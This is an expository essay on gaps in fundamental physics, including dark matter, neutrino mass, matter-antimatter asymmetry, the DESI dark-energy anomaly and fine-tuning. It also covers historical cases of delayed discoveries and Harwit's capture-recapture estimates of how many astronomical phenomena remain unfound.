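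The known law of gravity might itself be wrong. Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983 that Newton's law changes at accelerations below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, and his rule predicts the rotation of many galaxies well from their visible matter alone. But galaxy clusters would still need more mass than we can see, and the rule's supporters have struggled to match observations of the cosmic microwave background. Even if Milgrom is right, his rule would be a new fundamental law, so the known laws are incomplete either way.

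Searches for dark matter particles have found nothing so far. The LUX-ZEPLIN team in South Dakota monitors seven tonnes of liquid xenon for the flash that a particle would cause by hitting a nucleus. Using 280 days of data, the team set an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres on the effective target area that each proton or neutron presents to a dark matter particle about 40 times as heavy as a proton. For a heavy particle that interacted through the weak force as strongly as neutrinos do, that area would be around a billion times larger. An Italian group, DAMA, has claimed since the 1990s to see dark matter in a yearly rise and fall of the signal from its sodium iodide crystals, but two later experiments with the same kind of crystal did not find this pattern. None of these searches can succeed if dark matter interacts with ordinary matter only through gravity.

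Neutrino masses are the firmest gap, because physicists have reproduced the evidence with neutrinos from reactors and accelerators. For two types of neutrino, the probability that one turns into the other is

sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E),

where θ measures how much the types mix, Δm² is the difference between the squares of two masses in eV², L is the distance in kilometres and E is the energy in GeV. If neutrinos had no mass, Δm² would be zero and none would ever change type. Experiments give differences of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻³ eV². Even if the lightest neutrino has no mass, the other two must then have at least about 0.009 and 0.050 eV, which makes a total of at least 0.059 eV.

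The Higgs field gives a particle mass by linking its left-handed and right-handed forms, which differ in how the particle's spin lines up with its motion. Nobody has seen a right-handed neutrino, and the original Standard Model does not contain one. Drewes points out that a theory with neutrino masses needs some new particle or field if it is to keep the Standard Model's symmetries and remain valid at high energies. The KATRIN experiment in Germany reported in 2025 that the neutrino's mass is below 0.45 eV. Physicists also don't know whether the neutrino is its own antiparticle. If it is, some nuclei should very occasionally decay by emitting two electrons and no neutrinos, but no experiment has convincingly seen this.

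The third gap is why any matter is left. Particle collisions create matter and antimatter in equal amounts, and the two annihilate when they meet, yet the observable universe contains hardly any antimatter. Drewes gives the original excess of matter as 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ relative to the universe's entropy, which corresponds to about six protons and neutrons today for every ten billion photons in the CMB.

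Andrei Sakharov worked out in 1967 what a process must do to create an excess of matter over antimatter. It must change the balance between baryons (protons, neutrons and their relatives) and antibaryons, and treat matter and antimatter differently. It must also take place out of thermal equilibrium, because in equilibrium the reverse process undoes the change. The Standard Model allows the baryon balance to change at the temperatures of the very early universe. But the known difference between quarks and antiquarks is too small by many powers of ten, and with a Higgs boson as heavy as the real one, the universe cooled too smoothly to leave equilibrium in the way required. In 2025 the LHCb experiment at CERN observed for the first time that a baryon and its antiparticle decay at different rates. The difference, about 2.5 per cent, is in line with the Standard Model, so it doesn't help explain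 the excess.

The excess of matter over antimatter is weaker evidence of a gap in the known laws than the neutrino masses are, because the universe could simply have started with it. Most cosmologists reject this possibility because they believe in inflation, a brief period of accelerating expansion that would have diluted any earlier excess to almost nothing. They believe in inflation because it would explain why space is very nearly flat and why opposite sides of the sky have the same CMB temperature, although nothing could have passed between them without it. Drewes counts this geometry as a fourth fact that known physics leaves unexplained, but he thinks that the Higgs field might have driven inflation, which would require no new particle.

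### Where quantum theory and gravity conflict

Drewes notes that no observation so far requires a full quantum theory of gravity. The low-energy version that works for atoms is a series in powers of the energy divided by the Planck energy. Near the Planck energy, all the terms become about equally large, so physicists would have to measure infinitely many unknown numbers to predict anything there. General relativity suggests that nature reaches such conditions, since it predicts infinite density at the centre of a black hole and at the beginning of the universe.

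Black holes also raise a problem where gravity is weak. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that a black hole slowly radiates energy and eventually evaporates. In his calculation the radiation depends only on the black hole's mass, charge and spin, so two black holes that formed from different matter could end up as identical radiation. This contradicts quantum theory, in which the initial state can always be worked out from the final one. General relativity and quantum theory should both be reliable at the edge of a large black hole, so extreme conditions cannot easily explain the conflict. Two groups calculated in 2019 that the radiation could carry information about the original matter after all, but how that information gets out remains disputed.

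Nobody can currently check this by observation. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, far colder than the CMB around it, and would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate.

Quantum theory has another unsolved problem that does not involve gravity. Under its basic equation, a particle can be in a combination of two states, and a detector that measures the particle ends up in a combination of two readings. But people only ever see one reading. Textbooks therefore add a rule that a measurement selects one outcome at random, but they do not say exactly what counts as a measurement.

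Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation keep the equation and accept that both readings occur, in branches that no longer affect each other. David Bohm gave particles definite positions at all times, with the quantum wave guiding them. In a third approach, theorists change the equation so that combinations of states break down by themselves in large objects. The changed equation would be a new fundamental law, and experiments can test it. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that one such theory predicts, found none, and excluded the theory's simplest version.

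When Nature polled more than 1,100 physicists in 2025, 36 per cent preferred the traditional Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and 15 per cent preferred many worlds. If many worlds is right, no further law is needed to explain quantum measurement. Bohm's theory and many worlds predict the same results for ordinary experiments, so even a much stronger intelligence might be able to choose between them only by judging which is simpler.

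### Numbers that fit but look arbitrary

In 1998 two teams found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which meant the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The cosmological constant describes this acceleration well, but its size is puzzling. Quantum fields should have energy even in empty space, and adding up their contributions up to a maximum energy Λ gives a density of very roughly Λ⁴. The observed value corresponds to about (0.002 eV)⁴. Even if Λ is only 10¹¹ eV, well within the range colliders have explored, the estimate is too large by a factor of more than 10⁵⁴. At the Planck energy the factor is about 10¹²³. General relativity allows a constant of its own that could cancel the excess, but the two numbers would have to agree to at least 54 digits.

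The mass of the Higgs boson presents a similar problem. Any very heavy particle that interacts with the Higgs tends to raise the square of the Higgs mass towards the square of its own. Drewes puts the Higgs mass at about 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck mass, so if there are new particles near the Planck scale, contributions to the squared mass would have to cancel to about one part in 10³⁴. The strong force also has a puzzling number, an angle that measures how differently the force acts on matter and antimatter. The angle could have any value, and a large one would make one side of the neutron slightly positive and the other slightly negative. Experiments have found no such effect, so the angle must be smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰.

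Dijkstra (2018), in *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, argues that such numbers call for an explanation. He argues that physics at one energy should not depend on the fine details of physics at a vastly higher energy, so objecting to an extreme cancellation is more than a matter of taste. The principle has worked before. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the small mass difference between two kinds of kaon to estimate the mass of the charm quark, and experimenters found particles containing it later that year. Without the positron, the electron's mass would also require an extreme cancellation, because the energy of the electron's own electric field would be far too large.

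But calling a number improbable requires knowing how often other values occur, and physicists can observe only one universe. Dijkstra reports that Sabine Hossenfelder calls naturalness an ill-defined dogma and that Donoghue considers it aesthetic. Another argument doesn't require a new explanation for each number. Steven Weinberg pointed out that if the cosmological constant were much larger, matter would have flown apart before galaxies could form. If the constant varies between distant regions of the universe, observers can exist only where it is small. Dijkstra finds this kind of argument compelling for both the cosmological constant and the Higgs field. The argument still requires a law that makes the constants vary, and probably a great many regions that nobody can observe.

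The angle in the strong force is the better clue in this respect, since life would be almost unaffected if the angle were a million times larger. But the Standard Model's corrections to the angle are tiny, so it could have started small for no reason and stayed small.

### Anomalies under dispute

Physicists state a discrepancy in units of its standard error, written σ. Chance alone produces a discrepancy of at least 3σ about once in 370 measurements and one of at least 5σ about once in 1.7 million. Particle physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

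The most discussed anomaly in late 2026 is that dark energy may be changing over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler to trace the universe's expansion through time. They describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. To allow for change, the DESI team fits w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe compared with today.

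In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) combined this map with CMB and supernova data and found w₀ = −0.82 ± 0.05 and wₐ = −0.65 ± 0.20. With these values, dark energy became denser until roughly four billion years ago and has been thinning since. Adding the two parameters lowers χ², the standard measure of misfit, by 12.9. If dark energy is constant, an improvement that large has a probability of e^(−12.9/2), or about 1 in 600, which is 3.2σ.

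| DESI analysis | With the CMB | With the CMB and supernovae |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, one year of data | 2.6σ | 2.5–3.9σ |
| 2025, three years of data | 3.1σ | 2.8–4.2σ |
| 2026, same three years with a new hydrogen measurement | 2.7σ | 3.0–3.5σ |

The ranges reflect different collections of supernovae. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a Czech news article, volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats the 3.1σ without supernovae as the most reliable of the 2025 results. By that measure, the evidence has weakened slightly. The new measurement uses hydrogen that absorbed light from quasars nearly 11 billion years ago. Adame and colleagues found that it agrees very well with a cosmological constant and is about 2σ from the evolving model's prediction.

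The strength of the evidence also depends on the statistical method. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, used 2,884 supernovae and found a preference for changing dark energy of 2.5σ or 3.1σ, depending on how the best fit is defined. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a model for the range of values its extra parameters could have taken, gave only a weak preference. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) cites a Bayesian analysis of a similar combination of data that favored neither side, and reports that adding more detailed data on how galaxies cluster moves the result towards constant dark energy.

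Other checks support the anomaly. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regroups the DESI galaxies and still finds it at 3.2σ to 3.4σ. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, do not quite fit the standard theory either. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently from what astronomers expected.

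Neutrinos give another reason to take the anomaly seriously. Their mass adds to the density of matter, so the same data limit how large it can be. Assuming a cosmological constant, Adame and colleagues found that the neutrino masses add up to less than 0.0592 eV at 95 per cent confidence, almost exactly the minimum that neutrino experiments allow. Most of the values the data favour are below that minimum. If dark energy changes over time, the limit rises to between 0.13 and 0.17 eV and the conflict disappears. A mistake in how astronomers interpret the CMB could also produce both the anomaly and the low neutrino limit. Adame and colleagues tested one possibility, that the first stars made the universe's gas more opaque to the CMB than astronomers believe, but it contradicts measurements by the Planck satellite. According to the Czech article, the full five-year DESI analysis is expected in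 2027.

The two values of the present expansion rate differ by more. The SH0ES team measures distances to nearby galaxies using pulsating stars and supernovae, and gets about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). DESI and the CMB together give 68.1 ± 0.2, which is more than 5σ lower. An error in the CMB data alone would not explain the difference, because Adame and colleagues get 66.5 ± 1.3 without CMB data, from the hydrogen measurement and the abundance of deuterium. Their value is 4.3σ below that of SH0ES, but only 1.7σ below that of the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program, which also measures nearby galaxies and has larger uncertainties. The nearby distances could therefore still be wrong.

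Evolving dark energy does not help here, because it lowers the combined DESI, CMB and supernova result to 67.4, slightly farther from 73. DESI directly measures the expansion rate multiplied by the length of the ruler, so reaching 73 would take a ruler about 7 per cent shorter. Some theorists suggest that an extra form of energy in the early universe stopped the sound waves sooner, shortening the ruler. If both anomalies are real, they may need separate explanations.

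The muon's magnetism was a leading anomaly until 2025. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and short-lived particles around it, including any undiscovered ones, slightly change its strength as a magnet. In 2021 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, announced a measurement that raised the discrepancy with the predicted value to 4.2σ, and it reached about 5σ in 2023. Their final result, in 2025, was precise to 127 parts per billion and barely differed from the earlier ones. By then, though, theorists had revised the prediction, replacing an estimate based on collision data with supercomputer calculations of the strong force. This reduced the discrepancy to about 0.6σ, so no new law was needed to explain it. It is still unclear why the collision data disagree with the calculations and with one another. A stronger intelligence should be very good at problems like this, since this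 one needed a better calculation.

Some anomalies in the decays of B mesons, particles that contain a bottom quark, have faded too. In 2021 LHCb reported at 3.1σ that certain rare decays produce fewer muons than electrons, when the Standard Model predicts nearly equal numbers. In 2022 the team found that it had mistaken some other particles for electrons, and the discrepancy vanished. Two other anomalies remained in results published up to 2025, each at roughly 3σ to 4σ. B mesons seem to decay into tau particles, the heaviest relatives of the electron, more often than predicted, and the directions of the particles in one rare decay into muons do not match predictions. The second anomaly might be another problem of calculation, because theorists find it hard to estimate how charm quarks affect that decay.

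### How few additions might be enough

A long list of gaps does not require an equally long list of laws. Drewes starts from the fact that every other matter particle has both a left-handed and a right-handed form, and adds three right-handed neutrinos. A right-handed neutrino can have a large mass M without any help from the Higgs field, and ordinary neutrinos then acquire a mass of roughly

m ≈ F²v²/M,

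where v is 1.74 × 10¹¹ eV and F is the strength of the new particle's coupling to the Higgs field. The larger M is, the smaller m becomes, so physicists call this the seesaw mechanism.

Drewes's scheme adds three new particles. The lightest has a mass of several thousand eV, barely interacts, and makes up the dark matter. The other two, at around 10⁹ eV, give ordinary neutrinos their masses and create the excess of matter in the early universe. If the Higgs field drove inflation, the scheme would account for all four of his unexplained facts.

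If one of the three particles is dark matter, only two are left to produce the matter excess, and they can do so only if their masses differ by less than one part in a thousand. Drewes thinks existing experiments are unlikely to find them in that case. The dark matter particle should occasionally decay into an ordinary neutrino and a photon that carries half its energy. In 2014 astronomers reported a faint X-ray signal at 3,500 eV, which would match the decay of a 7,000 eV particle, but later observations have not confirmed it. The three particles also add 18 new constants whose values no theory predicts.

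Another proposal, SMASH, published by Guillermo Ballesteros and colleagues in 2016, also addresses the strong-force angle. It adds three right-handed neutrinos, a new quark and a new field. The field drives inflation, and one part of it, the axion, pushes the angle towards zero and serves as dark matter.

The seesaw formula shows why simplicity alone cannot settle the matter. A neutrino mass of 0.05 eV results from a heavy particle of mass M = 10⁹ eV with a coupling F of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and equally from M = 10²⁴ eV with F about 1.3. Experiments on ordinary neutrinos measure only the combination F²/M, so no amount of thought about those experiments could identify the right pair. A collider might produce the lighter particle, but the heavier one is far too massive.

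Physicists who expect a new framework argue that adding new particles does not resolve the conflict between quantum theory and black holes or the problem of the cosmological constant. The Higgs mass has also become harder to explain, because the LHC found none of the particles that most explanations of it required. Koren says the problem is now how nature can produce a low energy scale with no visible structure around it. He has studied theories in which spatial coordinates behave like quantum quantities, so that measuring one disturbs another. In these theories, events at very high energies directly affect those at very low ones.

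Effective field theory normally excludes such a link between high and low energies, but Dijkstra argues that the theorem physicists cite for the separation of energy scales is too weak to guarantee it. Gravity gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Collisions at higher energies probe shorter distances up to the Planck scale. Beyond that scale, a collision should produce a black hole, and adding energy only makes the black hole larger. If high and low energies are connected in this way, the cosmological constant and the Higgs mass might follow from one principle that nobody can express as a list of extra particles. No one has yet turned this idea into a theory that predicts either number.

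## Laws found late, and estimates of how many remain

A law can stay unknown because nobody has collected the evidence for it, or because nobody has understood the evidence already published. Both have happened often in physics, and in six well-documented cases we can judge how much of the delay better reasoning could have removed. Parity violation, general relativity and neutrino mass changed the fundamental laws. Superconductivity and Bell's theorem are derived principles. The cosmic background radiation is a particular fact, although it decided between two theories of the universe's history.

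### Results that nobody followed up

Parity is the symmetry between a process and its mirror image. Until 1957, nearly all physicists assumed that every law respects it, so the mirror image of any possible process would also be possible. The weak force violates parity, and an experiment in 1928 had already produced a hint of this.

Richard Cox and two colleagues in New York scattered electrons from radium off one target and then off a second to test whether a beam of electrons can be polarized, as light can. They counted more electrons on one side than on the opposite side. Physicists now know that electrons from radioactive decay mostly have left-handed spin about their direction of travel. The first target turned the beam through a right angle but turned the spin less, so the spin ended up pointing partly across the beam. A heavy nucleus deflects electrons with sideways spin more to one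 side than the other. The two counts would have been equal if the decays had produced as many right-handed electrons as left-handed ones.

Cox then switched to electrons from a heated filament, which have no preferred handedness and so could not show the effect. Physicists forgot the result until Lee Grodzins came across it in a literature review in 1958.

By then others had established parity violation by a different route. Two short-lived particles seemed identical except that they decayed into states of opposite parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang went through the published experiments and realized that none of them tested parity for the weak force. They proposed four tests, as a physicist recalls in the Swiss Physical Society's *The fall of parity*. Chien-Shiung Wu carried out one of them with a low-temperature group at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. NIST's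 *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law* describes the plan as uncertain, because the radioactive cobalt had to touch the crystal that cooled it yet lie at the surface so that electrons could escape, and the magnetic field that aligned the nuclei could have warmed the crystal. According to NIST, the team cooled the cobalt to within 0.003 degrees of absolute zero, cold enough for the nuclei to line up. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would have come out along the nuclear spin and against it, but clearly more came out against it.

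Cox's method, unlike Wu's, did not need refrigeration that physicists lacked in 1928. Some of the theory was available too. In 1929 Hermann Weyl wrote down an equation for a massless particle with only one handedness, but Wolfgang Pauli dismissed it in 1933 because it broke mirror symmetry. The 1928 data alone should not have convinced anyone, since a slightly misaligned target could imitate the effect. But someone who took both Weyl and Cox seriously could have asked for a better version of Cox's experiment in the 1930s. Better reasoning would have led to the right experiment about twenty years sooner, though physicists would still have needed its result to settle the matter.

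The cosmic microwave background has a similar history, with more missed chances. In 1941 Walter Adams used the 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson in California to record light from the star Zeta Ophiuchi. Gas along the way had absorbed certain wavelengths, some of which matched cyanogen, a molecule of one carbon and one nitrogen atom. Andrew McKellar noticed that some of these molecules were rotating, although hardly anything in such thin gas could have set them turning. At a temperature T in kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), the ratio of molecules in the first rotating state to molecules at rest is

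3 × e^(−5.45/T).

The factor of 3 counts the orientations of the rotating state, and 5.45 K is the temperature equivalent of the energy needed to start the rotation, which a photon with a wavelength of 2.64 millimetres supplies. McKellar's data gave a temperature of 2.3 K, which means a ratio of about 0.28. Without knowing it, he had measured the temperature of the background radiation that fills the universe. His figure was about 16 per cent below the modern value of 2.73 K, at which the ratio is 0.41.

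Ordinary starlight could not be the cause, because Arthur Eddington's model of the radiation between the stars implied a temperature of only about 10⁻⁸ K at that wavelength, according to Jodrell Bank Observatory's *Discovery of the CMB*. But in 1950 Gerhard Herzberg wrote in a standard textbook that the 2.3 K had only "a very restricted meaning".

George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted in 1948 that a Big Bang would have left radiation at about 5 K, according to a timeline from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their theory explained McKellar's measurement. But in 1950 Fred Hoyle, who opposed the Big Bang, argued against Gamow's version because it implied a temperature well above the one McKellar had measured. He does not seem to have asked whether the theoretical estimate was too rough.

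Radio engineers then began to pick up the radiation directly. Tigran Shmaonov found an excess of roughly 3 K in 1955. Martin Harwit, in *Physicists and astronomy* (1981), recounts that E. A. Ohm calibrated an antenna at Bell Labs in 1961 and found 2.1 degrees more noise than he could account for. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, also at Bell Labs, firmly established the excess in 1965. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton explained it to them, unaware that Gamow's group had made the same proposal more than a decade earlier.

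According to Jodrell Bank Observatory, the biggest puzzle of this history is why the background radiation wasn't discovered ten or fifteen years sooner. From 1948 on, someone who knew the research on both interstellar cyanogen and background radiation could have connected the two. They would still have had to rule out collisions as the cause of the cyanogen's rotation, but astronomers could have checked this by observing cyanogen in front of other stars. Collisions would produce different temperatures in different clouds, while background radiation would produce the same temperature everywhere.

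### Mercury's orbit

Le Verrier announced in 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun slightly faster than the pull of the other planets can explain. Simon Newcomb later put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet as the cause, but astronomers had other explanations that also fitted the number.

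In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, an orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution. With Hall's value and Mercury's 415 revolutions per century, this gives 43 arcseconds. Nobody could give a reason for the exponent. The Moon circles the Earth about 1,340 times a century, so under Hall's law its orbit should also turn by an extra 140 arcseconds or so. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. Hugo von Seeliger then showed in 1906 that a suitable amount of dust near the Sun would also explain Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds.

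General relativity gives the extra turn per revolution as

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein obtained the figure in November 1915 with nothing to adjust, whereas Hall and Seeliger had each chosen a number to fit.

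More observations of Mercury would not have helped much during those 56 years, because physicists lacked the concept they needed to explain them. Much of the raw material was already available. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s were already consistent with special relativity, though nobody saw this for forty years. Physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Einstein had the central idea, that free fall cancels gravity, in 1907 and needed another eight years to complete the theory, partly because he had to learn the mathematics. A much stronger mind might have had the theory before 1900, but it is hard to be confident about this because the steps to a theory look more obvious in hindsight.

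### Superconductivity and the need for cold

Physicists around 1900 disagreed about what happens to a metal's electrical resistance near absolute zero. Lord Kelvin thought the electrons would freeze in place and the resistance would rise without limit, while others expected it to level off or fall gradually. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied helium in Leiden in 1908, which let him cool metals to about four degrees above absolute zero. Within three years he had seen mercury's resistance vanish suddenly, which nobody had predicted.

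Superconductivity was discovered late because physicists could not cool metals enough to observe it. Before quantum mechanics, no one could have predicted it just by thinking about metals, so even a stronger intelligence would have had to build better refrigerators to find it. From the late 1920s on, the obstacle was calculating how it follows from quantum mechanics. Einstein, Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman all failed to explain it before a theory succeeded in 1957.

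More calculating power would have helped even after 1957. Chemists had made magnesium diboride since the early 1950s, and laboratories could buy it, but Jun Akimitsu's group in Japan did not report until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 K, then a record for a simple metallic compound. A ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, which physicists first made superconducting in 1987, superconducts at 93 K. That is above the 77 K boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which physicists had been able to make since 1883. With the right recipe, a Victorian chemist could have seen superconductivity 28 years before Onnes. But no theory at the time could have suggested the recipe, and physicists still do not agree on why the ceramic works.

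### The missing solar neutrinos

In the 1960s Raymond Davis filled a tank in a South Dakota gold mine with 380,000 litres of cleaning fluid. Occasionally, a neutrino from the Sun turned one of the fluid's chlorine atoms into argon. Every few weeks Davis flushed out the argon and counted the atoms, which had formed at a rate of about one every two days. From 1968 on, his counts were about a third of what John Bahcall had calculated from models of the Sun.

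Many physicists suspected, with some reason, an error in Davis's chemistry or in Bahcall's model of the Sun. Most of the neutrinos Davis could detect come from a rare nuclear reaction whose rate varies roughly as the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. A centre 4 per cent cooler than in the models would have cut the signal to a third.

Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed the correct explanation in 1969, a year after the first results. They suggested that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth, so Davis would miss most of them because chlorine responds only to electron neutrinos. Physicists had the right idea early, but they lacked a measurement that could show whether neutrinos were changing type or the Sun was cooler than expected.

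The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada provided it, using 1,000 tonnes of heavy water. One reaction with heavy water involves only electron neutrinos, while another involves all types equally. The first results came in 2001. By 2002 the team had measured 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million of all types together. Bahcall's models predicted 5.05 million, so the Sun was producing the right number of neutrinos, and about two thirds of them had changed type.

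In the mid-1980s, Herbert Chen suggested using heavy water to detect solar neutrinos. The relevant reactions were known well before that, so a better thinker might have suggested it ten years earlier. But building and filling the detector took most of the 1990s, and reasoning could not have replaced that work.

### Bell's theorem

Quantum mechanics was essentially complete by 1927. It predicts that measurements on two particles with a shared origin can give closely matching results however far apart the particles are. Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that the particles must therefore carry their results from the start, in some form the theory leaves out. For almost thirty years most physicists treated this as philosophy. Many also believed that John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that no such hidden information could exist. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out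 the flaw in his proof in 1935, but hardly anyone read her work.

John Bell showed in 1964 that experiments can test Einstein's view. A later version of his argument takes only a few lines. Suppose experimenters can measure the first particle in either of two ways, with results A and A′, and the second in either of two ways, with results B and B′. Every result is +1 or −1. If each particle carries an answer to both possible measurements, and the choice made at one particle cannot affect the other, then every pair has a definite value of

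AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, about 2.83. Experiments since 1972 have agreed with quantum mechanics.

The proof needs no data and no mathematics beyond what a physicist knew in 1927. The theorem added nothing to the laws of quantum mechanics, but it ruled out a large class of theories that might have replaced them. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a discovery that needed only intelligence, because a good enough thinker could have made it without any delay.

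### Why the six cases flatter reasoning

| Case | Evidence, theory or instrument available | Found | Main cause of delay | Would better reasoning have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity violation | 1928 | 1957 | Nobody followed up an odd result | Yes, by prompting the right experiment |
| Cosmic background radiation | 1941 (measurement), 1948 (theory) | 1965 | Specialists did not connect their results | Yes, by up to 17 years |
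| General relativity, from Mercury's orbit | 1859 | 1915 | No suitable concept of gravity | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Superconductivity | 1908 | 1911 | No way to reach low temperatures before 1908 | Hardly, before quantum mechanics |
| Neutrino mass, from the solar deficit | 1968 | 2001 | Suspected errors, and no detector for all types | Partly, perhaps by ten years |
| Bell's theorem | about 1927 | 1964 | Physicists thought the question closed | Yes, by the whole delay |

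Better reasoning would have helped in most of these cases, but that doesn't give a success rate for reasoning, because the table lists only laws that someone eventually found. The laws not yet found may well include most of those that cannot be found by reasoning.

The delays are misleading for the same reason. Suppose half of all laws take 30 years to recognize after the first evidence appears, and the other half take 300. A historian who looks back after a century will know only about the first half, and will report an average delay of 30 years when the true average is 165. Quantum mechanics is only about a century old, so no list can yet contain a consequence of it that takes 150 years to notice.

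Cox's result is also easier to pick out in hindsight. Physicists in 1930 had many other odd results, and most of them were mistakes. A stronger intelligence could not have followed up all of them without an enormous laboratory, so much of its advantage would have depended on how well it chose which ones to pursue.

### Harwit's estimate of undiscovered phenomena

If different people have searched independently, we can estimate how many things nobody has found. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Review on the astronomical estimators of number of flare stars* (Akopian, 2018) traces the idea to a 1786 paper by Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the population of France.

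Suppose astronomers with radio telescopes have found a kinds of object, astronomers with X-ray telescopes have found b kinds, and c kinds are on both lists. If the searches are independent and all kinds are equally easy to find, the X-ray astronomers should have found the same fraction of the radio list as of everything there is. So c/a = b/N, and the total is

N = ab/c.

With 30 kinds on the radio list, 20 on the X-ray list and 10 on both, the estimated total N is 30 × 20/10 = 60. The X-ray astronomers found a third of the radio list, so their 20 kinds should be a third of the total. Together the two groups have found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 kinds, which leaves 20 missing. The standard error of the total from chance alone is about 11.

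If there were also a thousand kinds of object that emit neither radio waves nor X-rays, both lists and their overlap would stay the same. The formula would still give 60, although the true total would be 1,060. However carefully astronomers apply the method, they cannot use it to estimate how many kinds of object neither search could detect.

Objects that are merely hard to detect cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose there are 80 kinds, half of them bright and half faint. The radio astronomers find 70 per cent of the bright kinds and the X-ray astronomers 45 per cent, while each group finds only 5 per cent of the faint ones. The lists again have 30 and 20 entries, but the overlap is now about 13, because both groups find mostly bright kinds. The formula gives about 47 instead of 80. The estimate can also come out too high if the two groups are good at finding different things, because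 their lists then share few entries.

*From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017) tests the formula on simulated pulsars in a nearby small galaxy. A satellite monitoring the real ones was still finding new pulsars after ten years, so some clearly remained undetected. The paper also examines refinements that ecologists and epidemiologists have developed for unequal chances of capture and non-independent samples. These refinements can correct for faint pulsars, but not for those whose beams never point towards the satellite.

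Harwit, an astronomer at Cornell University, applied this kind of reasoning to astronomical phenomena. His 1981 article lists 43 major ones, from stars and planets to pulsars and gamma-ray bursts, with their dates of discovery. He then compared the phenomena astronomers had found with only one kind of instrument with those they had found again, often by surprise, with a quite different kind. He explained the logic to Astronomy (2005) by comparing it to collecting baseball cards, where someone who rarely gets a duplicate probably still has most of the set to find.

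His calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events repeat. Suppose that there are N phenomena and each turns up m times on average. The distribution then gives n₁ = Nme^(−m) for the number that have turned up exactly once, n₂ = Nm²e^(−m)/2 for the number that have turned up exactly twice, and Ne^(−m) for the number that have not turned up. The number undiscovered is therefore n₁²/(2n₂), an expression that Viktor Ambartsumian introduced in 1968 to count flare stars. If, for example, astronomers had found 36 of the 43 known phenomena once and seven twice, about 93 would remain undiscovered, and the known share would be 32 per cent.

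Harwit's published estimates of how much astronomers have already discovered have varied. In 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?* reported that he and Roger Hildebrand put the known share at roughly a tenth to a third. In Physics Today (2003), Harwit wrote that astronomers had seen "perhaps 30 or 40%" of the major phenomena that light, cosmic rays, neutrinos and captured extraterrestrial material will ever reveal. By 2005 his estimate was between a third and a half. Disney, in *The Case Against Cosmology*, takes Harwit's original argument to mean that astronomers had made no more than a tenth of the crucial discoveries, which is much lower than Harwit's later estimates.

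Harwit returned to the question in a 2021 book, *Cosmic Messengers*. *Astronomy's upper bounds* (Moran, 2022) reports that Harwit counted 60 known phenomena, again estimated a total of about 100, and expected the search to take several more centuries. A rough calculation supports that timescale. If the total is 100, the number still missing fell from 57 to 40 in forty years. If astronomers kept finding the same fraction of the remainder each year, it would take about another 400 years before only one was left.

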